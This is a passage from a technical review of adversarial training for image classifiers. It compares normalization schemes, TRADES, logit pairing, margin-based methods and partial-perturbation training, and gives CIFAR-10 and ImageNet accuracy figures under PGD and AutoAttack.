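If batch statistics were the only problem, networks that do not use them should tolerate natural images well. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment at 16/255 with other kinds of normalization and with a vision transformer. Instance normalization computes a mean and variance for each channel of each image. The table compares shared with separate scales and offsets, using the adversarial set where there are two. (For the transformer, the original table seems to have the labels of the two sets the wrong way round.)

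| Network and normalization | Scales and offsets | Natural accuracy | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, layer | shared | 75.12% | 18.81% | 11.80% |
| ResNet, layer | separate | 62.56% | 26.98% | 16.90% |
| ResNet, group | shared | 81.85% | 21.94% | 14.50% |
| ResNet, group | separate | 70.27% | 29.36% | 18.30% |
| ResNet, instance | shared | 92.55% | 23.06% | 1.20% |
| ResNet, instance | separate | 52.29% | 25.27% | 16.10% |
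| Transformer, layer | shared | 92.21% | 33.60% | 1.84% |
| Transformer, layer | separate | 58.02% | 30.08% | 12.44% |

The transformer and the network with instance normalization collapsed just as the one with batch normalization had, so batch statistics are not necessary for the failure. But the networks with layer and group normalization kept most of their robustness even with shared parameters. With group normalization, sharing raised natural accuracy by 11.6 points and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.8, which looks like an ordinary trade-off. Xie and Yuille may have been partly right about group normalization, even if their explanation was wrong. Nobody has a good account of why the type of normalization makes a difference.

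Haotao Wang and colleagues went further in 2022 and removed the normalization layers. They argued that batch normalization cannot represent the different statistics of natural and adversarial images, and they adapted a type of network designed to train without it. Their ResNet-50 had 74.06% natural accuracy on ImageNet, two points less than after ordinary training. But Rebuffi and colleagues note that removing batch normalization in this way lowers robustness against stronger attacks. Mixed training with shared layers also produces high natural accuracy and robustness that falls as attacks get stronger, so removing normalization does not seem to have solved the underlying problem.

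More recent work on transformers has mostly used other methods. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) leaves a trained transformer's weights unchanged and adds extra tokens to its input. Training adjusts only these tokens, so that natural images keep the internal features they had before and adversarial images produce features close to those of their natural originals. Every image gets the same tokens, so there is no mode to choose. However, the training attack targets the original model without the tokens, so it does not adapt as the tokens change. As in the two-feature model, a defense can succeed against a fixed attack without providing real robustness, so a convincing test of this method must attack the model with its tokens in place.

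*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) is a theoretical analysis of a simplified transformer trained only on the adversarial loss. It does not address the effect of adding natural images.

### The gap between PGD and AutoAttack

Under ten-step PGD, the shared network of Zhang and colleagues at 8/255 looked almost as robust as the dual one, with 49.75% accuracy against 51.33%. Under AutoAttack, the gap grew to 39 points. So for at least 42.7% of the test images, the ball around the image contained a point that the shared network misclassified but PGD had missed.

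A gap of a few points between these attacks is normal. In *ExGrad*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a WRN-28-4 on adversarial images alone and measured 53.41% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 49.12% under AutoAttack. They also report results for AutoAttack's two PGD-based components separately. Accuracy was 52.69% under the component that maximises cross-entropy and 49.15% under the one that targets particular wrong classes, so almost all of the gap came from the targeted attack.

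The much larger gap in mixed training means that the network masks its gradients in the broad sense, since the robustness that PGD measured was mostly an illusion. Why PGD failed is less clear. The gradients may have vanished because the network was too confident, the loss surface may have led PGD to harmless points, or ten steps may have been too few. Zhang and colleagues do not report results for the individual components of AutoAttack on this network or run the diagnostic tests that Athalye and colleagues recommend. On ImageNet, at least, the gradients of Xie and Yuille's mixed network had not vanished, since the same attack found many more errors when it took 2,000 steps.

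Xie and Yuille found the same weakness in short tests when they trained networks with adversarial logit pairing, which penalizes differences between the class scores of a natural image and its adversarial copy. When they lengthened the training attack from 10 to 30 steps, accuracy rose from 47.3% to 48.8% under a 10-step attack, but from 3.3% to 23.0% under a 2,000-step attack.

#### Could the trade-off alone explain the collapse?

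With an equal mix, the average of the two error rates shows roughly which network the training should favour. Neither Rebuffi and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues make this comparison, but it follows from the accuracies Zhang and colleagues report.

| Network | ε | Average error with ten-step PGD | Average error with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| shared layers | 8/255 | 31.1% | 52.5% |
| dual, adversarial layers | 8/255 | 33.0% | 35.5% |
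| shared layers | 16/255 | 38.2% | 52.9% |
| dual, adversarial layers | 16/255 | 53.2% | 57.5% |

A network with shared layers has the same architecture as the dual network when it uses its adversarial layers, so it could in principle have reached the same weights. At 8/255, those weights would have been a far better compromise, with an average error 17 points lower under AutoAttack. But under ten-step PGD, the attack used in training, the shared network was slightly better. The collapse at this radius therefore looks like a failure of the training attack, which allowed the network to combine high natural accuracy with an apparently low adversarial loss.

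The shared transformer of Rebuffi and colleagues is a similar case. Its average error was 58.8%, compared with 34.5% for an adversarial-only network of the same architecture under their strongest attack. A conflict between two tasks cannot alone explain these results, since a much better compromise was available, but it may explain why natural images made the failure more likely. Non-robust features help less in adversarial-only training. In mixed training they lower the natural-image half of the loss, and the network can keep them if it finds a way to defeat the training attack. This explanation is an inference that no experiment has tested directly.

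At 16/255, by contrast, the shared network had a lower average error than the dual network's adversarial layers even under AutoAttack, because its natural accuracy was 31.9 points higher and its robust accuracy only 22.7 points lower. Weighting the two error rates equally would favor the shared network even if the training attack were as strong as AutoAttack. The dual network's adversarial layers would have the lower weighted error only if the natural weight α were below about 0.42. Some of the collapse at the larger radius may therefore be an ordinary trade-off, and a stronger training attack might not prevent it.

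#### Did earlier studies underestimate the loss?

Tsipras and colleagues used PGD to test their half-and-half batches and found a loss of 4.37 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In the networks of Zhang and colleagues, PGD alone would have shown a loss of only 1.6 points, while AutoAttack showed 39. The true loss in the older experiment could therefore be much larger than reported, and ruling this out would require a stronger attack on its networks.

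It could also be accurate. Wang, Mo and colleagues compared adversarial-only with mixed training, again with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and found losses of 3.8 points under PGD and 4.3 under AutoAttack. The contrast with Zhang and colleagues may come from how the images are batched. If natural and adversarial images go through the network in separate batches, each kind is normalized with its own statistics during training, even though both use the same layers. This is close to the arrangement with separate statistics and shared scales and offsets, which kept about 43% accuracy under AutoAttack. Tsipras and colleagues describe batches that were half natural and half adversarial, so their networks may have been closer to the arrangement that collapsed.

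A wide gap between accuracy under PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack can have causes other than natural images. Ye and colleagues developed a training method that combines the gradients of the natural loss, the adversarial loss, and the adversarial loss after a small worst-case change to the weights. For most batches, the method gives the natural gradient a negative coefficient, which subtracts some of what natural images would have contributed. As they allowed larger coefficients, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 56.51% to 59.23%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 51.25% to 49.96%. The gap widened from 5.3 to 9.3 points even though natural images had less influence on the training.

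## TRADES and its successors: the natural image as a reference point

Plain mixed training computes separate losses for the natural image and its attacked copy, and nothing in the objective compares the two predictions. A network can therefore lower the natural half of its loss with features that fail under attack. TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues built on their error decomposition, instead uses the natural image as a reference point. It trains the network to classify that image correctly and to give nearly the same prediction for every other image in the ball.

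### Two kinds of robust error

Robust error R is the sum of natural error N and boundary error B (right at the centre of the ball, wrong somewhere else in it):

R = N + B.

For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues under AutoAttack, that is 56.0% = 12.7% + 43.3%. Substituting N + B for R in the mixed objective gives

αN + (1 − α)R = N + (1 − α)B.

In terms of error rates, mixed training puts a weight of 1 − α on boundary error. The weight is 0.5 for an equal mix and reaches its maximum of 1 for adversarial-only training. TRADES replaces it with a free parameter β, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues write as 1/λ and set to 1 or 6 in their main experiments. TRADES can therefore penalise boundary error more heavily than adversarial-only training does, even though it has a separate loss for natural images.

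Putting too much weight on boundary error can favor a useless classifier. Zhang, Xing and colleagues give an example in which the input is a number between 0 and 1 and the correct label alternates between negative and positive every ε. A classifier that follows the labels has no natural error but 100% robust error, because every input is within ε of a change of label. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer. N + βB is β for the first and 0.5 for the second, so minimizing it favors the second once β exceeds 0.5.

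The same thing would happen on CIFAR-10 if training counted errors. Always predicting "cat" gives 90% natural error and no boundary error. The most robust model in Bunzel's survey has 6.4% natural error and 18.3% boundary error, so its total at β = 6 is 1.16, worse than the constant answer's 0.90. TRADES avoids this collapse because it uses smooth losses instead of error counts, so β only loosely sets how much boundary error counts relative to natural error.

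### The loss

With two classes, a network can give a single score f(x) whose sign is the predicted class. For labels y of −1 and +1 and a decreasing loss function φ, TRADES minimises

E[ φ(f(x)·y) + max over x′ in B(x) of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) ].

The product f(x)·f(x′) is negative when the two scores have opposite signs, meaning the attack has changed the decision. The correct label appears only in the first term.

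Zhang, Xing and colleagues prove that a sum of this type (with the first term suitably transformed) is an upper bound on how far robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error. They also prove that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every distribution. To test how tight the bound is in practice, they trained networks to tell handwritten ones from threes. The two sides of the bound differed by less than 0.007, but the robust error was itself only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it bounds.

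For more than two classes, the method compares whole lists of class probabilities. Writing P(x) for the network's probabilities on image x, the usual form is

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( P(x) ‖ P(x + δ) ) ],

where L is cross-entropy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

TRADES also changes the training attack. PGD normally searches for the image with the highest loss on the correct label, but here it searches for the image on which the model's prediction diverges most from its prediction on the natural image. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the natural image, so TRADES adds a tiny amount of random noise before the first step.

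### A two-class example

Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.70 on a natural image and 0.60 on the worst image in its ball, so it classifies both correctly. One change to the network might raise the natural probability to 0.99 and leave the attacked probability at 0.60. Another might also raise the natural probability to 0.99, but through features that the attacker can exploit, so that the attacked probability drops to 0.45 and the network misclassifies the attacked image.

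| | Starting point | Natural prediction improves alone | Natural improves, attacked gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural probability | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Attacked probability | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Equal mix of the two cross-entropies | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| KL divergence | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| TRADES loss, β = 1 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| TRADES loss, β = 6 | 0.49 | 2.76 | 4.45 |

Both changes lower the equally weighted loss, including the one that causes the attacked image to be misclassified. With α below about 0.45, this second change raises the loss, but at any α above zero, more confidence on the natural image by itself still lowers the loss, regardless of the predictions elsewhere in the ball. Both changes raise the TRADES loss, because extra confidence on the natural image lowers it only if the attacked prediction stays close to the natural one.

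This is the main reason to expect TRADES to retain robustness where plain mixing can lose it. In the experiment by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, a KL penalty was enough to prevent robustness from collapsing under an equal mix, which supports this expectation. The example also shows a drawback of the penalty, because TRADES penalizes the first change even though it harmed neither decision.

### Accuracy as β varies

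Zhang, Xing and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a range of β values at ε = 0.031, and tested each model with 20-step PGD. The last column is the difference between natural and robust accuracy, which equals the measured boundary error.

| β | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.8% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 51.9% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.4% |
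| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.0% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.1% |

The gain in robust accuracy per point of natural accuracy lost shrinks as β increases. Going from β = 0.1 to 1 gains about four points of robust accuracy for each point of natural accuracy lost, while going from 3 to 5 gains less than half a point. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, raising β across its whole range lowered natural accuracy by only a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points.

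The TRADES paper also compares TRADES with its own version of Kurakin and colleagues' mixed training on CIFAR-10. Mixed training gave 85.25% natural accuracy and 45.89% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. TRADES at β = 1 was better on both, with 88.64% and 49.14%. At β = 6 it had 84.92% and 56.61%, which is a third of a point less natural accuracy than mixed training and almost 11 points more robust accuracy.

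Running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 20 lowered accuracy by only about 0.2 points at either β, whereas Xie and Yuille's mixed network on ImageNet lost more than half its measured robustness between 20 and 2,000 steps. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (Levi and Kontorovich, 2023) lists a TRADES network with the same 84.92% natural accuracy at 53.08% under AutoAttack, which is 3.5 points below the PGD figure, an ordinary gap.

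TRADES may suit datasets with few classes better than those with many. According to *THAT* (2021), when there are many classes, most of the KL penalty comes from those with almost no probability, which people usually ignore when they read a prediction. *THAT* proposes comparing the network's internal features instead, and the largest features dominate that comparison.

### Logit pairing and the attack that undid it

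Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow had a similar idea a year earlier. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* trains on an equal mix of natural and attacked images, and adds a penalty equal to the squared distance between the class scores (logits) of each natural image and its attacked version. The motivation was that ordinary adversarial training teaches a network that both images are, say, dogs, but not that the attacked dog is closer to its own original than to some other dog.

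On ImageNet at ε = 16/255, the adversarial logit pairing penalty raised accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 27.9%. The attacks were targeted and took at most ten steps. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released model with up to 1,000 steps. Its accuracy fell to 0.6% under attacks with random targets and 0.1% under an untargeted attack. The penalty had made the loss surface around each image bumpier, so PGD needed more steps to find misclassified points, but those points were still there.

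Engstrom and colleagues point to two departures from the min-max objective. The loss includes natural images, and the training attack aims at a chosen wrong class instead of maximising the loss on the right one. Either could have contributed to the failure, but their experiments don't separate them. There is also some doubt about which model failed, because Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said their published figures came from other models, which they had not released.

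Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) ran a broader test in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They trained networks with and without logit pairing, either on batches of half natural and half adversarial images or on adversarial images alone. Their strongest attack took 400 steps from each of 100 random starting points. The attacks on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, were targeted. The perturbation radius was 16 levels for both datasets.

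| Dataset | Training | Natural accuracy | 10 steps, one start | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | half natural | 46.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | half natural, with pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | adversarial-only | 41.2% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | adversarial-only, with pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 16.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | half natural | 73.8% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
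| CIFAR-10 | half natural, with pairing | 70.4% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial-only | 65.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial-only, with pairing | 65.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

The Tiny ImageNet results repeat Xie and Yuille's finding on a smaller scale. All four networks perform similarly under a ten-step attack, but under the strongest attack the half-natural network is 6.9 points behind the adversarial-only one. Pairing recovers about four of those points, but adds nothing when the loss contains no natural images. This is roughly what one would expect if pairing stops the network from treating the two kinds of image separately. Natural images did no measurable harm on CIFAR-10, though robust accuracy was so low at this radius that they could hardly have done much. Each figure is based on 1,000 test images, so differences of a point or two mean little.

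*Adversarial Logit Pairing* also proposed penalties that use no attacked images, including one that discourages large logits. Mosbach and colleagues trained a network with this penalty on MNIST and measured 70.6% accuracy under the default PGD attack, but 5.0% under an attack with larger steps, more steps and 10,000 restarts. A penalty on a network's outputs can evidently make the gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples from the perturbation ball. TRADES also penalises outputs, so it needs the same strong tests. Its advantage over logit pairing is that its training attack maximises the same quantity that the penalty is meant to reduce.

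### Which prediction should move?

A penalty on the gap between the natural and attacked predictions can shrink it by moving the attacked prediction towards the natural one or by making the natural one worse. In the two-class example, if the attack holds the probability of the correct class at 0.50, the TRADES loss at β = 6 is lowest when that probability is only about 0.57 on the natural image.

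Waseda and colleagues studied this problem in their own mixed loss, which penalizes the distance between the network's internal representations of a natural image and its attacked copy. They found that, for more than 40% of the network's parameters, the gradient of this penalty pointed in the opposite direction to the gradient of the two classification losses.

They then split the distance term in half. Training with only the half that moves the natural representation towards the attacked one produced strong conflict. Training with only the half that moves the attacked representation towards the natural one produced little, so they keep only that half. The distance term then treats the natural representation as a constant (a stop-gradient), so the natural image really is a fixed reference point in that term, and only its own cross-entropy can change its representation.

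The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Gradient similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

| Network | Normalization layers | Stop-gradient | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | shared | no | 82.93% | 46.50% | 0.06 |
| ResNet-18 | shared | yes | 82.47% | 45.21% | 0.68 |
| ResNet-18 | separate | no | 84.35% | 47.96% | 0.14 |
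| ResNet-18 | separate | yes | 85.51% | 49.30% | 0.59 |
| WRN-34-10 | shared | no | 86.25% | 41.17% | 0.03 |
| WRN-34-10 | shared | yes | 86.60% | 42.04% | 0.31 |
| WRN-34-10 | separate | no | 87.13% | 47.31% | 0.01 |
| WRN-34-10 | separate | yes | 88.27% | 47.98% | 0.23 |

Gradient conflict predicts accuracy poorly. In ResNet-18 with shared layers, the stop-gradient removed most of the conflict, but natural and robust accuracy both fell. In the wider network, separate layers raised robust accuracy by six points while the gradient similarity stayed near zero. Waseda and colleagues reply that the stop-gradient also weakens the tie between the two representations, which then drift apart, and that shared normalization then harms them more. With separate layers, the stop-gradient raises both accuracies by about a point in ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, the same change raised ResNet-18's natural accuracy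 from 62.41% to 67.04% and lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.2 points.

#### One set of layers at test time

Xie and Yuille's dual batch normalization requires a choice between two sets of layers for every test image. Waseda and colleagues avoid this choice by using the second set only in training. Attacked images pass through the main layers and natural images through auxiliary ones, which are not needed after training. The main layers never normalize a natural image during training, but the network still classifies natural test images well with them, because the distance term trains it to reproduce the representations that natural images get through the auxiliary layers.

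They tested both sets of layers on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The main layers had 87.93% accuracy on natural images and 52.13% under 20-step PGD, while the auxiliary layers had 92.84% and 1.98%. A gap of about five points in natural accuracy remains, compared with nearly 15 in Xie and Yuille's network on ImageNet.

The complete method adds a small extra network that predicts the natural representation from the attacked one, and a rule for weighting the two classification losses. The adversarial loss is weighted by the previous epoch's natural training accuracy, and the natural loss gets the remainder. At 90% accuracy, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The natural loss therefore has most of the weight early in training and less as accuracy on natural images improves.

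With ResNet-18, this gave 87.82% natural accuracy and 49.02% under AutoAttack, a clear improvement on the 81.25% and 48.54% for TRADES. The result with WRN-34-10 is closer to a trade-off, though a favourable one. Natural accuracy was 6.56 points higher than for TRADES (90.89% against 84.33%), and accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.98 points lower (50.77% against 51.75%). Averaging the weights during training raised the robust figure to 54.03%, but Waseda and colleagues list no weight-averaged TRADES network for comparison. They also report that making the TRADES penalty one-sided improves TRADES.

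### Letting the representation change

All these methods train the network to respond to an attacked image as it does to the original. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, argue that this is too strict, because robustness requires the same label throughout the ball but not the same internal representation. They want the representation to change in proportion to the perturbation, as long as the label stays the same.

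The idea came from an experiment on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The researchers picked out the training images that the network classified correctly but that an attack could flip with a radius of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size. Reducing the perturbations on these boundary images to that radius, or to zero, hardly changed robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction raised natural accuracy. Doing the same to the other images badly damaged robustness. This contrast may be less surprising than the researchers suggest. If the network can't defend an image against a perturbation of 0.8/255, it is unlikely to defend it against one of 8/255, so full perturbations on that image may teach it little. The sizes of the two groups also matter, since changing a small group should have a small effect.

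Their method has two parts. It trains boundary images with a fixed, reduced perturbation, and it adds a regularizer called DICAR. For each training image, DICAR makes two augmented versions x₁ and x₂ (different crops, for example) and attacks both to get x₁′ and x₂′. It then blends the attacked versions and asks for a prediction that matches the same blend of the natural predictions:

P( λx₁′ + (1 − λ)x₂′ ) ≈ λP(x₁) + (1 − λ)P(x₂),

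where λ is now a blending weight between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 this reduces to P(x₁′) ≈ P(x₁), which is the tie that TRADES imposes. The natural prediction therefore remains the target, despite the argument that the network should register the perturbation. DICAR differs mainly in extending the tie to images between two attacked versions. Wang, Ye and colleagues report better trade-offs than four standard methods and 14 more recent ones, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

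### Excessive margins

Robustness at radius ε requires the decision boundary to be at least ε away from the image, and any further distance is unnecessary. Suppose that ε = 8/255, so the boundary needs to be 8 pixel levels away, but training pushes it out to 20 in some direction. The network then misclassifies images of another class that lie 12 levels away in that direction, with no gain in robustness at ε.

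*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) describes excessive margins as a possible reason for the loss of natural accuracy. It finds that as ε grows, more training images have excessive margins, and the boundary then moves into regions that contain natural images of other classes. It proposes pushing the boundary slightly during training to reduce some of the excess margin.

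Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli had made the same diagnosis and proposed helper adversarial training (HAT), which adds "helper" examples to the training set. Levi and Kontorovich describe HAT as an attempt to copy the discriminative features of an ordinarily trained network, and they compared it with TRADES. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, HAT had higher natural accuracy (92.06% against 90.35%) and higher accuracy under AutoAttack (52.06% against 49.50%). On CIFAR-10, it had almost the same natural accuracy as TRADES but was 4.2 points less robust. Reducing the margin therefore doesn't reliably improve the trade-off, at least in their tests.

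When adversarial training runs too long, robust accuracy starts to fall, and the usual remedies lower natural accuracy. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, report that helper examples recover some of the lost natural accuracy without lowering robust accuracy.

### Separate classes for attacked images

TRADES trains a network to make the same prediction for a natural image and its attacked version. Levi and Kontorovich instead give attacked images their own classes. A CIFAR-10 network then has 20 outputs and learns to label a natural cat "cat" and an attacked one "attacked cat". At test time, each of the ten original classes gets the larger of its two probabilities, so "attacked cat" counts as correct for either image. They hope that two simple boundaries are easier to learn than one complicated boundary around both kinds of image.

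The network reached 95.01% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to an ordinary network's 95.43%. Its robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 54.61% under PGD and 40.08% under AutoAttack, with both attacks designed to account for how the network combines its 20 outputs. In the same comparison, adversarial-only training reached 85.10% natural accuracy and 51.52% under AutoAttack, so the new method gained about ten points on natural images and lost about eleven under AutoAttack.

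The drop of 14.5 points from PGD to AutoAttack is also much larger than the two or three points for adversarial-only training and TRADES. Levi and Kontorovich attribute this to the training images, since PGD generated all the examples of the attacked classes. To check one possible source of gradient masking, they replaced the maximum over the two probabilities with a smoother function, which changed the results by only about 0.2 points. A classifier in the two-feature model can fail in a similar way, by fitting both the natural inputs and those from one attack while misclassifying inputs between them. We can only guess whether this network does the same, but its outputs for natural and attacked images hardly overlap, so it has learned to tell the two apart.

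More weight on the attacked classes brings the method closer to its competitors. The TRADES network has 84.92% natural accuracy and 53.08% under AutoAttack.

| Weight on attacked classes | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96.58% | 20.50% |
| 1 | 95.01% | 40.08% |
| 4 | 93.24% | 44.47% |
| 8 | 92.56% | 45.91% |

At a weight of 8, the network is 7.6 points better than TRADES on natural images and 7.2 points worse under attack. Someone who cared equally about the two accuracies would have little reason to prefer either method. The network's method is more useful where natural accuracy has to stay above 90%, the use Levi and Kontorovich have in mind. When they lowered β to bring TRADES to that natural accuracy, it lost almost all its robustness.

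On CIFAR-100, separate classes gave 75.18% natural accuracy and 18.17% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.73% and 24.12% for adversarial-only training. Natural accuracy rose about three times as much as robust accuracy fell.

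## Leaving some images unperturbed or perturbing them less

A natural example is an image with a perturbation of size zero. Mixed training then means choosing how far to perturb each image at each training step, from zero to ε.

The simplest scheme is to leave randomly chosen images in each batch unperturbed. Kurakin and colleagues saw little change in robust accuracy when they varied the number of such images, but their attack was weak. *NoiLIn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar experiment with PGD in training and AutoAttack in testing. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and gave the attack a wrong label for a random share of each batch, between 5% and 50%. PGD then moves those images away from the wrong class, often deeper into the correct one, and the network trains on them with their correct labels. As the share grew, natural accuracy rose and accuracy under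 AutoAttack fell.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues consider this equivalent to replacing part of the adversarial batch with natural images. The equivalence is only approximate, because an image that PGD has pushed away from a wrong class may be easier to classify than the original. Their final method instead flips the labels that the network learns from, which reduces the loss of robustness late in training.

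### Attacking a fixed part of the training set

Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*, divided the training set into two fixed parts, A and B. They attacked the images in A at every step and never attacked those in B:

min over θ of Σ over A of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + Σ over B of L(θ, x, y).

When each natural image is paired with its own attacked version, the loss reaches zero only if the classifier is right throughout every ball. Random replacement has nearly the same effect over many epochs, because an image left natural in one epoch will probably be attacked in another. Subset training, however, can reach zero loss with a classifier that is right throughout the balls around the images in A but only at the centres of the balls around those in B. The containment argument therefore does not apply, and any robustness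 around B has to carry over from A.

A surprising amount of robustness carries over to classes that were not attacked during training. In their main experiments, Losch and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and tested it with AutoAttack. They first attacked only one class, so 90% of the training images were natural. Robust accuracy on the other nine classes was 37.8% when the attacked class was cats and 17.1% when it was cars, compared with about 72% after attacking every class and almost zero after ordinary training.

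Classes with higher error rates under ordinary training generally transferred more robustness, even to unrelated classes. Training with attacks only on cats gave 53% robust accuracy on trucks, while training with attacks only on cars gave 35%. The transfer also depends on the radius. For cats, it fell from 58.0% at a radius of 0.25 to 12.0% at a radius of 1.

Robust accuracy on birds, the class in A, was 80% when only birds were attacked in training and 53% when every class was. One likely reason is that the network had to be robust only in the balls around birds and could achieve this by doing worse on the other classes. Another possible reason is a kind of label leaking, in which the perturbation itself is evidence for "bird" because every perturbed training image is a bird.

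#### Attacking the hardest images

Losch and colleagues also ranked individual images by difficulty, using the average entropy of an ordinary network's predictions during training. Entropy is high when a network spreads its probability over several classes. They then attacked only the hardest images.

| Training images attacked | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack (ℓ2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (10%) | 91.9% | 52.1% |
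| 10,000 (20%) | 91.2% | 59.1% |
| 15,000 (30%) | 90.5% | 63.3% |
| 20,000 (40%) | 89.7% | 64.9% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 89.4% | 66.3% |
| 40,000 (80%) | 89.4% | 68.7% |
| 50,000 (100%) | 89.2% | 69.0% |

When half the images were attacked, the network kept 96% of its robust accuracy, losing 2.7 points, and gained only 0.2 points of natural accuracy. A conflict between the two accuracies does not explain this loss well, because the bound for an equal mix would allow a loss of only about 0.2 points. More likely, the network learned less about robustness because it saw attacks on 25,000 images instead of 50,000. Losch and colleagues did not train a network on the 25,000 attacked images alone, which would have shown what the natural half contributed.

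Attacking random images worked about as well as attacking the hardest ones, while attacking the easiest gave higher natural accuracy but much lower robust accuracy. Losch and colleagues suspect that variety among the attacked images matters more than their closeness to the decision boundary. Hard images may even be harmful, since *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that removing them late in training makes a network more robust.

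The choice of images mattered most in the ℓ∞ norm at 8/255. Robust accuracy dropped to 0% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when only the hardest 10% of images were attacked in training. It did not collapse when the attacked 10% were the easiest images or were chosen at random, so the proportion of natural images alone cannot have caused the failure. Losch and colleagues compare the failure to catastrophic overfitting. Using more and smaller attack steps in training reduced the problem but did not remove it, which is further evidence that the training attack is part of the cause.

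The weight on the natural images also matters. In another experiment, Losch and colleagues attacked ten of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, then kept the network's features and trained a new final classifier on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8% when every CIFAR-100 image had equal weight, which made α about 0.9, and 30% when they increased the weight of the attacked images until the attacked and natural images had equal weight in total.

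#### Choosing images to save time

Other researchers leave images unperturbed mainly because attacks are slow to compute. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) runs a simple attack on every training image to find the vulnerable ones, then uses adversarial training only on those. It reports comparable robustness with training 2 to 3.5 times as fast.

Some methods choose which images to attack anew in each batch. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* attacks a quarter of the batch, chosen by distance from the decision boundary. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) selects the images whose outputs change most when the input changes slightly. Either method may attack an image that it skipped in the previous epoch, so both are closer to random replacement than to a fixed split.

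### Stopping the attack early

Friendly adversarial training attacks every image but often stops before PGD has used all its steps. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*. Besides the maximum number of steps K, the attack has a setting τ, the number of extra steps it takes after the network first makes a mistake:

1. Start at the natural image.
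2. Check the network's prediction. If it is wrong and τ is 0, stop and train on the current image. If it is wrong and τ is above 0, reduce τ by one.
3. Take one PGD step, and return to the check unless K steps are complete.

Suppose K = 10, τ = 1 and each step is two levels. If the network first misclassifies the image after two steps, the attack takes one more step and stops. Each colour value has then moved by at most six levels, although the ball allows eight. If the network never misclassifies the image, the attack runs for all ten steps. When τ = K, the method is ordinary PGD training.

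With τ = 0, the attack stops before its first step whenever the network misclassifies the natural image, so the network trains on that image unperturbed. At the start of training on ten classes, the network misclassifies about nine in ten images, so friendly training is almost the same as ordinary training. The perturbations grow as the network improves. Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe this as a curriculum, in which the network learns from easier examples before harder ones.

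Stopping the attack early also differs from mixing in natural images at random because it does not change the number of robust errors counted in training. A ball that contains a misclassified point counts as one error whether the attack returns the nearest such point or the worst one, assuming the attack always finds one if it exists. Stopping early does reduce the cross-entropy loss. If the correct class has a probability of 0.40 where the attack first succeeds and 0.02 at the worst point, stopping at the first point lowers the loss from 3.91 to 0.92. Early stopping therefore limits the influence of images that the network is far from being able to defend.

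Zhang, Xu and colleagues give a different reason, which they call cross-over mixture. They plotted an intermediate layer's outputs for two CIFAR-10 classes. After 20 steps of PGD, the outputs for attacked images of the two classes were heavily mixed, but they stayed mostly apart when PGD was stopped early. The researchers acknowledge that the mixing may not be visible in the images themselves. Balls around different photographs rarely overlap at 8/255, so the mixing probably reflects the current network's limitations rather than a contradiction in the data.

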